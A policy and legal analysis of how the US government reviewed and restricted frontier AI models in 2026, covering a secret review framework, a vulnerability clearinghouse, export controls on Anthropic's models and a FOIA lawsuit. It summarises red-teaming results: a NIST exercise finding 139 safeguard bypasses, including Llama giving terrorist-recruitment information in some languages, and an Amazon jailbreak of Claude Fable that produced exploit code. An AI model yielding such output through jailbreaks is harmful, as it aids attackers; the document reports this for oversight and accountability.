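The information in the right-hand column comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The two outlets are not fully independent, since Nolan's information about the limit on employees' access came from Axios. Nolan also had a separate source, who confirmed that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

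If the reports are right, the framework is narrower than the order because it excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and covers only closed models, whose developers control access. An open model could score as high on the NSA's benchmark as a closed one and still escape review. The strongest open models are Chinese, so the exclusion would leave out many of the models that worry officials in Washington. Some American companies with open models disliked the exclusion because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed.

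The reported limit on employees' access is ambiguous. Nolan took it to mean that a company's own staff would have restricted use of their model during the review. If so, the framework would affect internal deployment, which governments have mostly left alone. But the limit could instead apply only to government employees handling the company's model, which would make it an ordinary precaution against theft. The text of the framework would presumably settle this.

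Reviewing a version close to launch makes it more likely that the government tests the same model customers get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix anything the reviewers find.

The framework was still unpublished in September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive" (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy had already sued under FOIA for records of the policy (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

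### GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) of the order created a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. AI models can now find flaws in software faster than people can repair them, and several organisations may waste effort by scanning the same program. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the repairs. The Treasury leads it, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and companies take part voluntarily.

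In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. The announcement contained no count of flaws received or repaired, no list of participating companies, and no information on which AI models GOLD EAGLE uses. Without this information, outsiders have only the administration's statement that the system works.

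Describing an unrepaired flaw publicly would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it secret. That reason mostly disappears once users have installed the repair, and it applies weakly to summary statistics, such as the number of flaws received in a month or the median time to fix them. An auditor could check these statistics against GOLD EAGLE's intake log without publishing any flaws.

Banks, by contrast, are concerned about who inside the government will see what they submit. According to American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, the Treasury had promised banks that it would keep their scan results private and away from regulators, but GOLD EAGLE exists to share findings between agencies. An auditor could use access logs to check whether the Treasury had kept its promise. Another risk, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a federal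 store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could attract attackers.

### What developers disclose about government tests

With CAISI's reports halted, developers' own documents are one of the few places its findings might appear. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its abilities, risks and safety tests. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found, but none from CAISI.

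CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have found flaws and reported them privately. Readers can't tell which from the cards. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the company to take the model offline, which would have left little time to add anything to a card. By Transformer's count, CAISI also had about $15 million in 2026, roughly a sixth of its British counterpart's funding, and less than a third of its staff.

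Developers have disclosed CAISI's findings before. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. So a company can describe a government test publicly without giving attackers much help. But the company decides what to include, and it has an interest in leaving out flaws it hasn't fixed.

### Two accounts of the Mythos tests

In the first half of 2026, US intelligence agencies and Anthropic tested the company's Mythos model on sensitive government computer systems. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

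Later that month, an unnamed US official gave AP a milder account. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Finding a flaw in a system is different from breaking into it, so the two accounts imply very different levels of danger, but they may describe the same test. Suppose Mythos examined 20 systems, found flaws in 18 of them within hours, and broke into two some days later. Someone who heard "flaws in 18 of 20 systems within hours" could easily repeat it as Warner's version, while the official's version would be literally correct. The official also left open whether Mythos eventually broke in.

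Neither account is strong evidence. Warner was repeating someone else, although the person he named was in a position to know. The unnamed official may have had direct knowledge, but readers can't judge that, and an official might want to play down a failure of government security.

The test record would probably resolve the disagreement quickly. An auditor would need to know how many systems were tested, when the model found each flaw, and when any break-in succeeded. The auditor would also need to know whether the model started outside the network or already had a user's account, and how much help people gave it.

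The auditor should also ask whether other tools had found the same flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing against restrictions on the models, and they based their judgment on commercial security work, not the classified tests. Only running other tools on the systems used in those tests could show whether Mythos was unusually dangerous to those systems.

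### A report that officials withheld without classifying it

In October 2024, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. The organisers drew the participants from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round with 457 people (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, who were among the organisers, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). Two teams attacked models and applications that four companies had volunteered. The teams also judged whether NIST's published list of generative AI risks was useful for planning such attacks.

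The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarised an investigation by WIRED. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when participants asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Participants also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

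NIST never published the report. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which dates the decision not to publish to January 2025, the month President Trump took office. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, so the evidence for the motive comes mostly from unnamed sources.

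Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone classified the report. Participants in the exercise came from the general public, company representatives attended, and people who took part have since discussed it openly. But a year later, Kennedy and colleagues still called the sponsor an "undisclosed" government partner.

Earlier publication of the report would have let other developers test their own models for the language weakness in Llama, and let the public comment to NIST on the categories that participants found vague. Without the report, outsiders also can't tell how many of the 139 methods were variations on one trick, how serious they were, or whether the companies have fixed them.

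## Why are decisions to restrict or release a model so hard to review?

NIST could shelve its red-teaming report without issuing any order, but cutting customers off from a commercial AI model is much more visible. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, before any judge had examined the evidence for them.

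### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were built on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company had told Reuters the government tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

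Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department unit that runs export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a filing in the group's FOIA lawsuit. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

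*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had given their evidence only verbally.

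Anthropic later repeated the Amazon tests on other models, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. An auditor with the Amazon report, the prompts and ordinary access to those models could check this fairly quickly. That check wouldn't settle whether the directive was justified, because officials may have worried that the same jailbreak would allow something more harmful. To judge that, the auditor would also need the government's own assessment and its tests from before the release, which might show why officials approved the model and then reversed the decision in three days.

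On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved partners. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for its models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

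### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China and doesn't publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June.

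The letter cited two main grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

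Both grounds apply to exports, but Anthropic's customers used the models remotely, on servers the company controlled. The government's theory depends largely on a rule about "deemed exports". If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats that as an export to Canada. The question was whether someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has received the model's technology in the same way.

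The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that a considerable stretch. A user never sees the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release of a technology, because it doesn't reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, three BIS advisory opinions from between 2009 and 2014 treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members doubted BIS already had that power.

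The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, gradually transferring some of the ability. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a customer's machine, yet the export rules don't count giving a foreign national that version as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic but isn't exact. Distillation may be a more practical threat than reconstructing source code, since Anthropic itself has warned that foreign developers extract abilities from its models by systematic questioning.

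Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the legal definition of technology best, but ordinary customers never receive them. Individual answers might also qualify if they contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools. In that case, the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, so the legal argument depends on the disputed jailbreak. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention individual answers.

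The directive's breadth is also a problem, because the military-intelligence regulation covers specific countries but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown describes this as unprecedented. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before treating the models as an emerging technology.

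### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export-control, emergency and administrative law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the directive while the case continued.

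Anthropic did not join the case. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and it was negotiating almost daily with the officials who could restore its models. The lawsuit therefore came from a company that had lost access but had probably never seen the Amazon report.

Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its case, and Legion then dropped it. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from her firm, Spencer Fane.

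Federal courts decide only live disputes. Legion wanted a judge to cancel a restriction, but once the restriction ended, a ruling would have changed nothing for the company. Judges normally dismiss such cases as moot, without deciding whether the government acted lawfully. Legion withdrew its case voluntarily, but it would have had to overcome this problem to continue.

Short restrictions are especially likely to escape review in this way. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, only seven of them after Legion sued. Judges decide requests for preliminary injunctions faster, but often on written statements, before either side has to hand over its files.

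Mootness has exceptions. A defendant usually can't end a case by stopping the disputed conduct unless it shows that the conduct isn't reasonably likely to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his challenge to his placement on the no-fly list, although the government had removed him years earlier. Courts can also hear a dispute that is too brief to litigate in time and likely to affect the same plaintiff again. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But a small company that has its service back has little reason to keep paying lawyers to establish a principle.

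### The limits in export-control law

Even a live case would have met another obstacle. People normally challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful. The court judges the decision on the record the agency had at the time. For the directive, that record should have included the Amazon report and any government technical assessment, so ordinary review could have put this evidence in front of a judge.

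Congress excluded most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), the department's work under the Export Control Reform Act is exempt from the APA's rules on rulemaking and hearings (5 U.S.C. §§ 551 to 559, except § 552) and on judicial review (§§ 701 to 706). People can still request records because § 552 is the Freedom of Information Act.

The statute has two exceptions, both for penalties. The department must offer a hearing before fining anyone for breaking the export or anti-boycott rules. A licence requirement isn't a penalty, so Anthropic could have obtained that hearing only by defying the directive and waiting for the department to seek a penalty.

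Courts have read the exclusion broadly. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about 3D-printed gun files, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that Congress had made the Commerce Department's functions under the Act "in effect, judicially unreviewable". Challengers can still argue that officials acted outside the powers Congress gave them (*ultra vires*). Changji Esquel, a textile company, made this argument after the department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The trial court denied it a preliminary injunction, and the D.C. Circuit (2022) upheld the denial, according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage.

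To win an *ultra vires* claim, a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers, not just that its reading of the statute is debatable. The objections to the Anthropic directive are good, but they depend on disputed meanings of "technology" and "release", so they might have succeeded under the APA but failed as an *ultra vires* claim. Such a claim also concerns the limits of an agency's power more than the quality of its evidence, so a judge could have ruled for or against Legion without reading the Amazon report.

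Companies can also appeal within the department under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules. They have 45 days to appeal to the under secretary, who must give written reasons for the decision. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it, and the under secretary's decision is final. In this case, the under secretary would have been reviewing a letter signed by a superior.

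The exclusion is older than the 2018 Act. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called an earlier version unnecessary and recommended its repeal. It accepted that exports were a sensitive subject and wanted courts to review decisions in a way that burdened foreign policy as little as possible. Congress still included the exclusion in the 2018 Act.

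### A request instead of an order

The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through a request rather than export controls. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

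The public release followed on 9 July, after what OpenAI described as a green light from officials. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

There was no public order for a court to cancel, and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Another company that wanted the model would have had to prove that the government had blocked its access. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed officials' pressure for the removal of their posts, because they hadn't shown a clear enough link between the pressure and the removals. OpenAI's public statement would have made such a link easier to show for GPT-5.6, but an excluded company still wouldn't have known whether officials had rejected it or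 OpenAI had never proposed it.

An informal request still leaves records. The reported events suggest that at least the following exist, though some may be only notes of a call.

| Record | Likely holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The request to limit the release | ONCD, OSTP, OpenAI | Who asked for what, and whether OpenAI could refuse |
| Altman's memo to employees | OpenAI | How the company understood the request |
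| Proposed customers and officials' feedback | OpenAI, White House offices | Which customers officials turned down |
| Government test results | The agencies that tested the model, perhaps OpenAI | Whether the evidence supported a restriction |
| Changes to the model and the final approval | OpenAI, Commerce, Treasury | Whether the changes dealt with the concern |

Outsiders can request the agencies' copies under FOIA, but FOIA doesn't cover records that only OpenAI holds. A court or Congress would have to demand those. If an official gave feedback by phone and took no notes, OpenAI may have the only written account.

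### How trusted partners are chosen

OpenAI sent the government a list of customers for GPT-5.6 and received feedback on it. Its executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House made its choices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick listed the organisations approved for Mythos in an annex to the letter of 26 June and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

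Protect Democracy told the court in September that neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them were public, and the government has withheld emails that name partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the first organisations to regain Mythos were all American. Semafor reported that US officials had worried about the links to China of an earlier Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Nationality and foreign ties evidently mattered, but outsiders can't tell whether a company's size, security record or political connections did too.

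Suppose two firms test banks' computer systems for weaknesses, and only one gets access to Mythos. That firm may find flaws its rival misses and could win the rival's clients within weeks. The rival can't correct a mistake in its file or compare itself with the firms that were given access, and it may not know that anyone considered it.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in May that a draft of the executive order would let officials pick winners and losers by helping to select partners. Firms left out might also be less prepared for new cyber threats, though Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks. If the list of partners is secret, a developer could also leave out a customer for commercial reasons and let it assume that the government had objected.

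An auditor could compare the list of partners that developers proposed with the list that officials approved, and ask for a dated reason for each refusal. The auditor could then publish the number of refusals and the general reasons without naming any partner.

### The government's case for speed and discretion

If the government was right about the jailbreak, it had good reason to hurry. A working jailbreak can spread online within hours, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An ordinary regulation would probably have taken months. According to Sacks, officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to act.

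Officials also had reasons for discretion. Attackers might have learned how the jailbreak worked from an explanation detailed enough for outsiders to test, and thieves might have used a published list of partners to work out where to look for access to Mythos. Acting case by case also let the department restore Mythos to selected users after two weeks, and its spokesman, Benno Kass, cited that speed in defending the process. The review framework that might have handled OpenAI's case didn't exist yet. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

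Most of these reasons weaken with time. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, so officials could have described the jailbreak at much lower risk. A judge could also have examined the evidence without making it public, because BIS's rules allow the agency to show classified grounds to a court without showing them to the other side.

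## Can a freedom of information lawsuit open the records?

A lawsuit for documents avoids the mootness problem that Legion would have faced. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to ask a federal agency for its records, and to sue if the agency refuses or doesn't answer in time. The requester doesn't need to have suffered a loss or to give a reason, and the dispute continues until the agency hands over the records or a court rules that it may withhold them. The agency must release a record unless one of nine exemptions applies.

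The most important FOIA case about AI so far is *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, in the federal trial court in Washington. Protect Democracy wants the unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, the names of the trusted partners, and the government's legal basis for the programme. On 30 October 2026 the government told the group that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on that refusal when it published the article a week later.

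### Which White House offices FOIA covers

FOIA covers federal agencies, including some offices in the Executive Office of the President, but not the president, the president's immediate staff, or units that only advise and assist the president. Courts decide whether an office is covered by looking at its powers. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that the predecessor of OSTP, the White House science office, was an agency because it evaluated federal science programmes as well as advising the president. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), the same court held that the National Security Council was not an agency.

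Protect Democracy sued ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and BIS, which runs export controls. FOIA plainly covers the Treasury and BIS. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that OSTP has its own FOIA regulations, and that ONCD proposed some in March 2026. Having drafted these regulations, either office would struggle to argue that FOIA doesn't apply to it.

A freedom of information lawsuit cannot open records that exist only in the files of the National Security Council or the president's chief of staff. This limit could matter more if the White House takes over AI testing from the Commerce Department. People could still request records that moved to the Office of the National Cyber Director, but not records created at the National Security Council.

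### Asking for a faster answer

Protect Democracy sent the four agencies essentially the same request on 7 August. It asked for the text or terms of both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, along with the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for each. The request excluded the classified benchmarks and the thresholds for coverage, which made the search easier and removed the government's best reason to refuse.

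An agency normally has 20 working days to tell a requester what it will release and what it will withhold. Requesters who show a "compelling need" can get expedited processing, which puts them ahead of others in the queue. To show this, a group like Protect Democracy has to establish that its main activity is spreading information and that the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. The agency must decide within ten calendar days whether to expedite.

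ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". OSTP asked Protect Democracy to send the request again by another route, and the other two agencies didn't reply within ten days. The group sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction. Protect Democracy's (2026) proposed order would require the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and produce the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

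Judges use a test from *Al-Fayed v. CIA* (2001) to decide whether a request is urgent. They ask whether the request concerns a matter of current exigency, whether delay would compromise a significant interest, and whether it involves federal activity. Protect Democracy gave several reasons why delay would do harm. Arthur Rothrock, the founder of Legion LegalTech, described choosing which model to build on as "a bet placed blind". Josh Becker, a California state senator, told the court that legislators were about to vote on AI standards that might overlap with a federal framework they couldn't read. The liability protections that GOLD EAGLE depends on were also due to expire on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to extend them.

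The expiry date was probably the best of these arguments, because judges have ordered fast processing before similar deadlines, such as the expiry of parts of the Voting Rights Act and the end of a census. But that argument applied only to GOLD EAGLE. For the framework itself, the group mainly argued that companies release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and that each one may go through a review under rules the public can't see. A fixed deadline isn't essential, since one judge ordered fast processing of records on warrantless wiretapping because of a continuing public debate.

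An order to expedite would have decided only how soon the agencies had to answer. They could still have claimed every exemption they later did. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Suing may still have helped. Protect Democracy sued after 25 days and had a full answer within 84. The conservative group America First Legal asked ONCD for different records in 2025. ONCD refused to expedite that request in December and had sent nothing more by the following February, when the group sued, according to its *Complaint* (2026).

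### What the government produced

OSTP made the first release in mid-September. Nearly all of its 132 pages were redacted. According to Marcus, who published extracts, the pages revealed little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that agencies had given to AI companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and records showing the legal authority for both programmes. ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October with a letter and a Vaughn index.

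A Vaughn index is an agency's list of the records it is withholding, with a description and a legal ground for each. It is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit tried to make these cases fairer. Requesters can't easily argue about documents they haven't seen, and judges don't have time to read thousands of pages to check an agency's claims. The index gives both something specific to examine. Agencies usually don't have to produce one until a requester sues.

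| Records in the index | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index is informative even though the government released none of the records in it. It shows that the framework is a seven-page document with a title and a date. It also shows that in mid-September, well after the June restrictions on Anthropic's models had ended, officials were still telling companies which partners the government had approved. One of the 28 messages is a letter from the Commerce Department, probably Lutnick's 26 June letter listing the organisations that could use Mythos again.

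According to Bot Mutiny, none of the 30 records is described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Perhaps nobody wrote such terms down, or the agencies looked in the wrong place. Protect Democracy can challenge the search, and the agencies would then have to describe where they looked and why. They have to make a reasonable effort to find the documents, even if they don't find every one.

The only record offered on legal authority is a draft of the executive order, written nine days before the president signed the final version. It would be worth knowing if the agencies did no later legal analysis of GOLD EAGLE or the framework.

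### How a judge checks a refusal

The agency has to justify withholding a record, and the judge considers the question afresh instead of deferring to the agency's decision. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, for example, has said it reads FOIA in favour of disclosure and its exemptions narrowly. But the Supreme Court said in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that exemptions deserve a fair reading, not a narrow one, which is less favourable to requesters.

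FOIA cases rarely go to trial. Officials submit sworn declarations explaining the withholdings, and the judge usually decides on those and the index. In *America First Legal Foundation v. USDA*, Judge Garcia (2025) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the declarations must be reasonably specific and show that the information logically fits the exemption. They also fail if other evidence contradicts them or shows bad faith.

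Judges defer more when national security is involved. Millett (2025), in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*, wrote for the same court that judges use "great caution" before ordering disclosure in such cases, and that an agency's justification need only be logical or plausible. So a judge who doubts that publishing a list of partners would help foreign spies will usually accept an official's sworn prediction that it would. Judges defer because officials know more about threats than judges do. That reason applies much less to plain facts, such as when someone classified a document.

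FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to state what proportion of each document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. ONCD replied that it could not separate anything from any of the 60 pages. That is hard to believe of the framework, because officials who classify a document are supposed to mark the classification of each paragraph. They can therefore normally black out a secret threshold and release the paragraphs around it.

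The judge can settle such doubts by reading the records privately, which lawyers call in camera review. The Supreme Court held in *EPA v. Mink* (1973) that FOIA didn't let judges inspect classified records to check whether they were properly classified, and Congress amended the Act the next year to allow this. Judges don't have to review the records, and many prefer to ask for a better declaration first. But they are more willing when the records are short and the dispute depends on what they contain, and both are true of these 60 pages.

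Having the judge read the records privately has limits. Protect Democracy's lawyers wouldn't see the pages, so they couldn't point out that a supposedly secret sentence had already appeared in the press. The judge might also be unable to tell whether a dull technical detail would help an attacker. If the judge found the government's explanation inadequate, the judge would probably order a fuller one, and any release would come later.

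### Exemption 1: did anyone classify the framework?

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526. Someone with the authority to classify a document must have done so; it doesn't qualify just because it is sensitive.

The White House official's remark on 3 August that the framework was unclassified is fairly good evidence that nobody had classified it by then. But the official spoke anonymously, and judges seldom treat anonymous remarks to reporters as official statements. The government could also say that the official was mistaken or meant only part of the text.

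Bot Mutiny quotes ONCD's letter as predicting "grave damage to national security", which falls between the executive order's levels of serious and exceptionally grave damage. The wording may just be careless, but the government should have to state which level applies, who chose it and when.

The government should also have to show that this person had the power to classify. ONCD didn't exist when President Obama named the officials with that power in 2009, so the government would have to identify a later grant of authority or a classifier in another agency. If the framework repeats details of the NSA's classified benchmark, its drafters could have carried over the NSA's classification without having that power themselves. But that would justify withholding only the passages that repeat those details.

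Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, if the government has not already officially released the information to the public. The agency must consider each document separately, and its head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part in the decision or direct it. So if ONCD's leaders classified the framework in September, they may have acted lawfully. The timing would still look bad, because the order forbids classifying information to avoid embarrassment. A judge would probably want to know why a text that officials had been willing to call unclassified in early August had become dangerous to release by October.

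White House staff went through the framework with AI companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that participating companies would get the details. Protect Democracy could use this to argue either that the government had given up its right to secrecy or that the framework was never classified.

The argument that the government gave up its right to withhold the records by sharing them with AI companies is weak. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit considered classified reconnaissance photographs that the US ambassador had shown to members of the UN Security Council. It held that the government could still withhold the photographs because it had never released them to the general public. Sharing records with a few AI companies doesn't release them to the general public either. Protect Democracy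 might argue that its case is different if the companies kept copies, since the diplomats had only looked at the photographs.

The meeting is more useful as evidence that the framework wasn't classified. People can normally see classified information only if they have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information. Some staff at AI companies have clearances, so the meeting is weak evidence if everyone there had one. But if some attendees didn't, officials either mishandled classified information or, more likely, didn't think the framework was classified. The attendance list would help to settle this.

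The government has a similar problem with the 28 messages about trusted partners. Officials sent most of them to companies by email, and ordinary email isn't an approved way to send classified information. Officials may have used a secure system, or they may argue that each name is harmless alone but the full list would show thieves which organisations to attack for access to the models. The argument about the full list is the government's best, because the executive order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts. But it would not obviously justify withholding the number of partners, or the names of those that had announced their access publicly.

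### Exemption 3: is a customer list a cyber threat indicator?

Under Exemption 3, an agency can withhold information that another statute requires it to keep secret. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits so that they will tell the government and each other about cyber threats. The Act qualifies as a secrecy statute because it orders agencies to withhold the information it protects and cites Exemption 3, as Congress has required of new secrecy statutes since 2009.

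But the Act's secrecy rule protects only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that someone has shared with the federal government. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a flaw in a program or a method of getting past a security control. A defensive measure is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat, such as a signature that recognises a particular virus.

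The name of a bank that uses Mythos doesn't seem to be either of these. The government could reply that the list is part of a defensive measure, because the partners get early access to repair their systems. But the Act protects the technique or tool itself. If it also protected the name of everyone who used one, the customer list of almost any security company would be secret.

The claim looks even weaker for the framework, because the government wrote it rather than receiving it from a company. If the framework quotes a vulnerability report from a company, the Act might protect that passage, but not the remaining pages.

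Protect Democracy has a much better argument about the meaning of "cyber threat indicator" than about whether the Act had expired. The Act's protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026. The Senate voted in August to extend them again, to 11 December, and Protect Democracy expected the House to agree. Even if that extension had failed, the expiry argument probably wouldn't help, because the newest withheld record is dated 17 September and the Act's rules still apply to information that the government obtained before the expiry date.

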